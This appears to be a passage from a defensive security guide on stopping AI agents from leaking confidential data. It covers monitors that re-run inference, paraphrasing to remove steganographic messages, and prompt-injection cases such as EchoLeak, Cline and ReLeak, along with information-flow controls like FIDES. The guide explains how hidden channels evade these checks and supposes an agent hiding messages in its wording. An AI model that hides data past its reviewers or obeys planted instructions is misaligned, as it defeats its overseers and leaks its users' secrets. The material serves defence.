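In practice, the repetition isn't perfect, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order in which a processor adds them. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. In experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, this left more than one possible choice for only about 2% of tokens.

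One proposed check is to log every prompt, response and seed, and re-run a random sample on a separate, trusted server. At each position in a sampled response, this server works out which tokens an honest server could plausibly have chosen. If there are A such tokens, an attacker who wants to avoid detection can convey at most log2 A bits at that position, which is zero when only one token is plausible.

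Suppose a response has 500 tokens and 2% of the positions allow two choices. The attacker then has 10 usable positions with one bit each, so the response can carry at most 10 hidden bits.

For the largest model tested, with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues estimated that the check would reduce the information an attacker could take out to less than 0.5% of the amount possible without it. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take over 200 days instead of about one, and the model might have lost much of its value by then.

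The check takes fairly little compute because the trusted server can process the whole text in one pass, which is several times more efficient than generating it, and needs to check only a sample of responses. But the operator has to maintain secure logs and a second system that the attacker cannot reach. The attacker must also be unable to predict which responses the server will check.

The paper gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions. The difference matters because the method classifies individual tokens. If errors were independent, at a 1% rate the method would flag at least one token in almost every honest response of 500 tokens, while at 0.01% it would do so in about one response in twenty. Rinberg and colleagues let each operator decide how to combine the token classifications into an alarm.

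The estimated slowdown also depends on the prompts given to the model. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) found that it fell to between 60-fold and 118-fold when an adversary controlled the prompts.

#### Combining evidence from many responses

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a successor to this method. It reports that between 41% and 87% of honest responses, depending on the model, contained at least one token that differed from the re-run, so an operator cannot treat every mismatch as an attack. The new method gives more weight to mismatches where the tokens were not close to a tie, because rounding is less likely to explain those, and accumulates evidence over many responses.

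The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1. After each response, it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses contain such a mismatch, and λ determines how strongly the score reacts. The monitor sets λ before seeing the response.

Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A suspicious response multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other response halves it. If one honest response in ten is suspicious, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so honest traffic doesn't raise the score on average. Four suspicious responses in a row would raise it from 1 to about 915.

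The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. By a theorem in probability, a score that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of reaching that level, however long monitoring continues. Allowing another 0.5% for the possibility that q is too low gives a total false-alarm risk of at most 1%. The actual monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different standard for what counts as suspicious.

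Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four models on simulated sequences of 250 responses. When the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor detected every attack, typically after 6 to 14 responses, and never raised a false alarm. They also tested the classification rule from Rinberg and colleagues. That earlier paper hadn't specified when to raise an alarm, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose to raise one at the first token the rule rated dangerous. This version missed all of the same attacks and raised an alarm in every honest sequence.

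An attacker who knew the seed was harder to detect. With one model, the monitor caught every attack that leaked about 0.026 bits per token, but with another it caught none at 0.030. At that rate, a 500-token response carries about 15 hidden bits. Stealing a large model's weights would therefore be very slow, but a 64-bit key could leak in five responses. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't protect small secrets.

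The guarantee against false alarms also requires the operator to collect honest responses while the server is known to be safe. The operator may need to repeat this after changing the hardware or software, or if users start asking different kinds of questions.

#### What re-running would miss

Both methods check whether the server ran the model correctly. They would not detect a message that the model itself hid in its wording, whether on its own initiative or on instructions planted in a file, since the trusted server would receive the same prompt, calculate the same probabilities and reproduce the same text. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude this case.

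The method could therefore help the company in the example rule out a compromised server, but it could not clear the accounts agent of suspicion. The company would also need the model's weights and the seeds, so if it rents the model from a provider, it has to rely on the provider to do the checking.

### Rewriting the text

A reviewer who cannot reliably detect hidden messages can have a trusted person or model paraphrase every text before it is released. Like a postal censor, the reviewer then doesn't need to know whether a text contains a message. The paraphrasing model should have no access to the confidential files, so that it can't add secrets from them to the text.

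Paraphrasing a document can remove hidden marks much more thoroughly than cleaning up its format. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) tested several kinds of marks and found that no single format clean-up removed all of them, but rewriting by a language model did.

In other tests, paraphrasing reduced the hidden information but did not eliminate it. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026) reports that paraphrasing cut the capacity of one channel from about 39 to about 14 bits per kilobyte of text. At the lower rate, a 20-kilobyte report could still carry about 280 bits, enough for a 256-bit access key.

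Rewriting only the texts that look suspicious is much less effective, because the result depends on the detector. Dimgba and Williams compared three policies for messages hidden in word choice:

| When the system rewrites a response | Hidden messages it stopped | Clean responses it rewrote |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| When a sensitive detector flags it | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
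| When a detector with few false alarms flags it | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

A message counted as stopped if the recipient couldn't recover all of it, so some information may still have leaked. The messages were only one to four bits long. The results support rewriting all text that crosses a sensitive boundary, provided it remains usable afterward.

#### Messages in the meaning

Anwar and colleagues tested two paraphrasing prompts on their six nationality signals. Two signals were in the summaries' formatting, two in their wording and two in their meaning, such as which facts a summary emphasised. Before paraphrasing, the trained reader could use every signal with 100% accuracy.

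Paraphrasing with a mild prompt, which asked for all details to be kept, left five of the six signals readable with 84% to 100% accuracy. A more aggressive prompt greatly weakened the signals in formatting and wording, but the two in the meaning remained readable with 95% and 100% accuracy. A good paraphrase preserves meaning, so it also preserves any message that depends on meaning. To remove such a message, the reviewer has to decide which facts and opinions the text needs and delete or replace the rest.

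Anwar and colleagues had deliberately trained a model to put these signals in a single type of document. They accept that signals models develop on their own may be less regular and easier to disrupt. Their experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

Paraphrasing may not be a reliable test for hidden messages. Anthropic has checked for hidden reasoning by training one copy of a model on another model's original reasoning and a second copy on a paraphrase of it. If the two copies perform equally well, the original may have had no hidden content, or the paraphrase may have preserved it. If the second copy does worse, the paraphrase may have removed hidden content or damaged the ordinary reasoning.

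### Figures and code that have to stay exact

Aggressive paraphrasing damaged the content of 12% to 24% of the loan summaries, depending on the signal, according to a language model that compared the versions. Paraphrasing with the mild prompt damaged about 3% overall. Some errors were serious. One paraphrase replaced an exact amount of $11,457 with "more than $11,000", and another turned annual expenses into monthly ones without changing the number, making them twelve times too high. Paraphrasing also changed "full-time" to "permanent" and twelve years to a decade and a half.

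These errors affected decisions, and an average score can understate the harm to people who use the text. On summaries without any hidden signal, aggressive paraphrasing lowered the Sentinel's overall accuracy by only three points, but its accuracy on applications it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59% because the vaguer summaries left out signs of financial trouble.

The company could limit this risk by separating figures from prose. A program copies the approved figures into a fixed-format table, and the trusted model rewrites only the commentary. The reviewer then compares every number, date and unit in the new commentary with the approved table. Contracts and quotations are harder to handle because their exact wording matters.

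Code is even harder to rewrite safely, since a small change can break a program or introduce a security flaw. A formatting tool can standardise the layout safely, but it leaves many of the programmer's other choices unchanged. A language model can rewrite more of the code, but someone then has to test and review it again. Passing the tests doesn't prove the program behaves as before, because tests rarely cover every case.

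Anderson describes a similar contest between software authors, who might mark their programs to prove ownership, and pirates, who try to remove the marks by rewriting the code. If the author is better than the pirate at changing code without affecting what it does, some marks will survive. An active warden can block hidden messages completely if he understands the material at least as well as the sender and can separate the message from the content. In many other cases, he can only reduce how much gets through.

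A reviewer is unlikely to meet both conditions for a large program written by a capable agent. If the code is going to an outsider who must not learn a particular secret, it is safer to have it written by an agent that has never had access to that secret.

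## Keeping file contents from leaving the machine

Checking an agent's text helps only if the text passes through the reviewer. An agent that can send email or make web requests can send file contents directly out of the company without a covert channel. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to leak anything, because a stranger can plant instructions in the material it reads.

### How planted instructions cause a leak

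Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in an email, web page or other material that a language model will read. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database program runs a stranger's text as a command. A language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from anyone else's. It may therefore follow an instruction in a supplier's email as if the user had written it.

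Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, where someone talks to a model directly and tricks it into saying something it shouldn't. Developers who confuse the two may overlook the risk to their own users' files because they think the problem only embarrasses the model's maker.

He calls the conditions for such a leak the "lethal trifecta":

- The agent can read private data.
- It also reads untrusted content, meaning text that an attacker could have written or changed.
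- It can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data.

In the example company, the press agent reads public forums and can use the web, but the only figures it has are approved for publication. The accounts agent has the confidential figures but reads only the company's own records. If the company now lets the accounts agent read and answer suppliers' emails to sort out unpaid invoices, that agent will meet all three conditions.

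Untrusted content can even come from a service the company trusts. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool returned error responses asking AI agents for the user's login name, the address of the project's code repository and the agent's own instructions. Alibaba Cloud said the prompts were meant to counter automated abuse and that it would stop sending them. The developer who reported the responses did not provide the information, and The Hacker News found no sign that any agent had.

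### Three disclosed cases

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that could read a company's emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and SharePoint documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. An attacker could plant instructions by sending an email. The data could then leave as part of a web address (Willison, 2025).

The research group Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and its official record, CVE-2025-32711, appeared that June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10. GCVE lists the product as a hosted service, so Microsoft could fix the flaw on its own servers without customers installing anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use.

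The developers of **Cline**, an open-source coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, but the setup was flawed. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, any GitHub user could start the agent by opening a report, and the agent could edit files and run shell commands. It also had access to secrets used to build and release the software, so AgentWiki counts the case as an example of all three conditions.

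The researcher Adnan Khan published the flaw on 9 February 2026, after the maintainers had ignored his emails. They merged a fix about half an hour later and deleted the vulnerable workflows the same day, according to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*.

On 17 February, someone used a compromised publishing credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes this to the same flaw. The vulnerable workflows had been removed eight days earlier, so the credential had probably leaked before that and remained valid.

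The harm was limited. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) describes OpenClaw as non-malicious and the added installation command as the only change to the package. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) reports that the developers published a corrected version, marked the bad one as deprecated and revoked the credential.

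**ReLeak** is a set of three further flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich (2026) disclosed them in *ReLeak* on 3 December for the security company Cato Networks. Copilot could again read a company's emails, chats and files, and an attacker again only had to send an email, which the recipient didn't need to open. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), data could leave through an image's web address, a link to a saved file, or code, and a sandbox's documented block on outbound traffic had failed.

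Microsoft closed the three paths on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026. Cato knows of no affected customers, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). This is only moderately reassuring, because a leak may leave no sign.

Faisal also quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, which the same team found. This may be partly because of how vendors usually fix these flaws. Willison listed more than a dozen similar flaws in other products up to mid-2025, and found that vendors had usually blocked the route by which the data left. The assistant could still read private files and strangers' text, so anyone who found another route could leak data again.

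### Which condition each defence removes

UT Austin lecture slides on sandboxing advise users to count how many of the three conditions apply before starting a run. The task often makes one of them unavoidable. For example, an agent that reviews a stranger's code has to read that code, so the user should either keep secrets out of the agent's reach or switch off its network access.

Researchers at Meta turned this into a rule, which AgentWiki summarises. An agent may meet at most two of the three conditions in one session. If it needs all three, a human must supervise it.

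| Defence | What it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower file access | Private data that the task doesn't need | The agent can still leak the files it does need |
| Network allowlist, a list of the only destinations the agent may contact | Routes to every other destination | A permitted destination may pass the data on |
| Approval before sending | The agent's ability to send anything on its own | People may approve without reading |
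| Information-flow tracking | Forbidden combinations of data, recipient and untrusted influence | Labels may be wrong, and the agent's choices can reveal information |

The accounts agent needs both the figures and the suppliers' emails, so the company should restrict its ability to send data off the machine. The agent could draft replies for an employee to send.

Some products instead try to detect and remove planted instructions. Willison distrusts these filters because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways, and he considers a 95% detection rate a failing grade in security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past a filter, 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

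Information-flow tracking records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, then applies fixed rules before the agent acts, so it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. CaMeL, a 2025 design, divides the work between two language models. As *AutoDojo* (2026) describes it, a privileged model writes a program from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model reads the untrusted data but cannot call tools. Text planted in a file can then change a value the program uses, but not the program itself.

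CaMeL also checks each tool call against the origin of its data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) calls this more precise than a sandbox, which applies the same permissions whatever the agent is sending. The paper criticises CaMeL's use of a Python subset for its programs, because several features of that language make it hard to analyse a program before it runs and to guarantee where information will flow.

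### How a label follows a value

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system from Microsoft called FIDES. FIDES labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and which people may read it.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was. If S₁ and S₂ are the lists of permitted readers, the result may go only to people on both lists:

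S = S₁ ∩ S₂

Suppose the reviewer asks the accounts agent to compare a supplier's email with the unpublished figures and send him a summary. With FIDES, this would work as follows:

1. **Reading.** The file tool returns the figures with the label "trusted; readers: reviewer and finance director". The email tool returns the supplier's message with the label "untrusted; readers: reviewer and supplier".
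2. **Hiding.** FIDES compares these labels with the label of the conversation so far. Either document would make the conversation's label stricter, so FIDES stores both in variables. The main model sees the variables' names but not their contents.
3. **Processing.** The main model asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to write the summary from the two variables. FIDES stores the summary in a new variable with the combined label "untrusted; readers: reviewer".
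4. **Requesting.** The main model asks to send the new variable to the reviewer. FIDES replaces the variable's name with the summary and keeps the label attached. The main model has read neither document, so its decision to send the summary and its choice of recipient still count as trusted.
5. **Checking.** Ordinary program code, not a language model, decides whether the email may go out. The decision to send and the choice of recipient must be trusted, and everyone who will receive the summary must be a permitted reader. If R is the set of recipients, the second rule is R ⊆ S. Here both sets contain only the reviewer, so FIDES sends the email.

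If the main model had tried to send the summary to the supplier, FIDES would have blocked the email and given the model the reason, so that it could try something else. It would also have blocked a copy to the finance director, who was not a permitted reader of the supplier's message. The reviewer might consider that unreasonable, but the rule doesn't take into account that the supplier wouldn't mind.

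An instruction in the supplier's email could still spoil the summary, for instance by making the quarantined model leave it empty. Where this matters, Costa and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that requires the message itself to be trusted. Under that rule, the agent could no longer send summaries of outsiders' emails.

Sometimes an agent's next step depends on what an email says. The main model can then query the quarantined model with a question that has a fixed set of answers, such as whether the supplier wants a meeting, and receive only the answer. Costa and colleagues extend the label to record the type of answer. A policy can then accept a yes or no from an untrusted source, because one bit is unlikely to carry a planted instruction. A policy for releasing such answers from confidential files would need more care, since a single bit may be the secret and repeated questions can reveal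 more.

#### Flows that labels don't follow

FIDES tracks data as they pass between tools, but not what someone could infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent emails a bank only when profits have fallen, the email reveals the fall even if its text is harmless. Costa and colleagues exclude such leaks from their guarantee, along with leaks through timing and the length of network messages.

FIDES does not enforce noninterference, which its designers considered but found too strict. The agent would practically have to stop using any tool with publicly visible effects once it had used one that might read a secret. FIDES can still stop an agent from sending a confidential file to an outsider, but a company using it has to deal with covert channels separately.

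### How secure and useful FIDES was

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in May 2025 on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They paired each task with every attacker goal in the same environment and assumed that the attacker planting the instructions knew which tools the agent had. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

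The table gives the number of successful attacks and, for runs without any attack, the percentage of tasks that each system completed.

| System | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
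| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy checks stopped every attack that broke the rules, with or without the rest of FIDES. The best earlier defence, which has the model set aside unneeded tools before it starts, let 20 attacks through.

These counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored as successful attacks but the researchers, after inspecting them, did not. In some, the agent took an action the policy allowed, such as sending a Slack message without a link. In others, the attack altered a text without changing what the agent did or revealing anything confidential. A count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though planted text may still have had an effect.

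The security result also depends on correct labels. AgentDojo doesn't supply any, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. An administrator doesn't know in advance where an attack will come from, so they may trust a source that later proves dangerous.

Policy checks halved the ordinary agent's average task completion across the four environments, from 84% to 42%. FIDES with checks completed 50%, recovering about 8 of the 42 points lost. With checks on both agents, FIDES did worse only on travel tasks, where the policy let many tools run on untrusted data and GPT-4o often had trouble using the variables.

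FIDES did better with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1. With policy checks on for both, its task completion rate was 16 points higher than the ordinary agent's, and its score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Costa and colleagues also report that FIDES with o1 came within 6.3 points of the ordinary agent with policy checks off, but this measures only how much hiding data in variables reduces task completion. Both models are now old. Newer ones would probably handle the variables better, but they still could not complete tasks that the policy forbids.

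### Remaining difficulties and the designers' replies

#### Permitted destinations

A network allowlist controls where data go first, but not where they end up. SearchLeak, another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows this. *Une vulnérabilité critique de Microsoft 365 Copilot* identifies it as CVE-2026-42824 and credits the security company Varonis with the discovery. One click by a user could expose emails, login codes and calendar details. *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OneDrive and SharePoint files were also at risk.

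*Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reported in June that the data left through Microsoft's search engine. Researchers discovered the flaw, although headlines referred to hackers and attackers. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, and customers didn't have to install anything, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Kritiek zero-daylek in Microsoft 365 Copilot gedicht*.

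Email has the same weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if a sandbox permits email, an agent following a planted instruction can still send secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL and FIDES therefore check each message's contents and recipients as well as the service that carries it. This works only if the list of recipients is accurate. If the agent posts to a shared channel, the list has to include everyone who can read the channel, including people who join later.

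#### Tired users

An approval prompt can stop a leak if the user reads it. According to the UT Austin slides, prompts fail when users are fatigued, and Costa and colleagues add that an attacker may talk the user into agreeing. A prompt may also show too little. A user who sees the name of an attached file but not its contents cannot tell whether the agent has added something to it.

FIDES reduces the need for approval prompts by applying fixed rules. A company can then ask employees to review only the actions that the rules would block but that might be legitimate, such as copying the finance director on the summary. The prompt should show the recipient and the full text, and explain which rule the action would break.

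#### Labels that spread

When an ordinary agent with labels reads one untrusted email, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the agent can no longer do anything that requires trust. Confidentiality labels spread too, because each new source can shorten the list of permitted readers but never lengthen it. This spread of labels explains most of the ordinary agent's drop from 84% to 42%.

Costa and colleagues' main approach is to keep restricted data in variables, so that the data affects only the results that use it. They also mention an earlier method, which several of them helped develop. It identifies the messages that influenced a model's answer and has the model regenerate the answer from those alone. The new answer then needs only those messages' labels. Another idea is to tell the model about the labels and rules, so that it can look for a permitted way to do the task.

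None of this helps when the user wants the agent to obey an untrusted document. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to make a payment. FIDES blocked them as intended, since a real request in such a file looks the same as a planted one. An employee can solve this by checking the file and giving the payment details to the agent directly.

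The system also needs a way to assign labels. In the tests, an email's permitted readers were its sender and recipients, although people may legitimately have shared it more widely. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could mark a document as trusted after a filter finds no planted instructions in it, but they warn against relying on this too much, because the guarantee would then be only as good as the filter.

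Other designs use a language model to make the rules more flexible. According to *AutoDojo*, Progent has a model update the rules at each step, while DRIFT has a model check whether each action fits the original plan. Both may permit more useful work than fixed rules, but an attacker may be able to mislead the model that writes or applies the rules.

### Reviewing a deployment

A reviewer can work outwards from the files to the network:

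1. **List what the agent can read.** This includes login credentials, notes from earlier sessions and anything that the product's default permissions leave open. Remove whatever the task doesn't need. Cline's bug-sorting agent did not need access to release credentials to sort bug reports.
2. **List who can write what the agent reads.** Emails, web pages, bug reports and downloaded code are untrusted, and so are error messages and other replies from outside services.
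3. **List every route out.** Besides email and web requests, these include images and links in the agent's answers, comments on public websites, uploaded code and published software packages.
4. **Check each session for all three conditions.** If a session meets them all, try to remove one or divide the work. One agent could extract invoice numbers and amounts from suppliers' emails into a fixed form, and another could compare the forms with the confidential accounts.
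5. **Restrict the network.** Block everything by default and allow only the destinations the task requires. For each of these, find out who can read what arrives there and whether the service forwards it. Then test the block with harmless data, since ReLeak got past one that existed in the documentation.
6. **Add information-flow rules where all three conditions must remain.** Label the most sensitive files and the outside sources before anything else, and measure how many ordinary tasks the agent can still complete.
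7. **Require approval for the few actions left over.** If employees approve nearly everything within seconds, the prompts are too frequent or too hard to understand.
8. **Prepare for a leak.** Keep a record of outgoing messages where the agent cannot change it, and a list of every credential the agent can read. After an incident, revoke those credentials as well as repairing the flaw.
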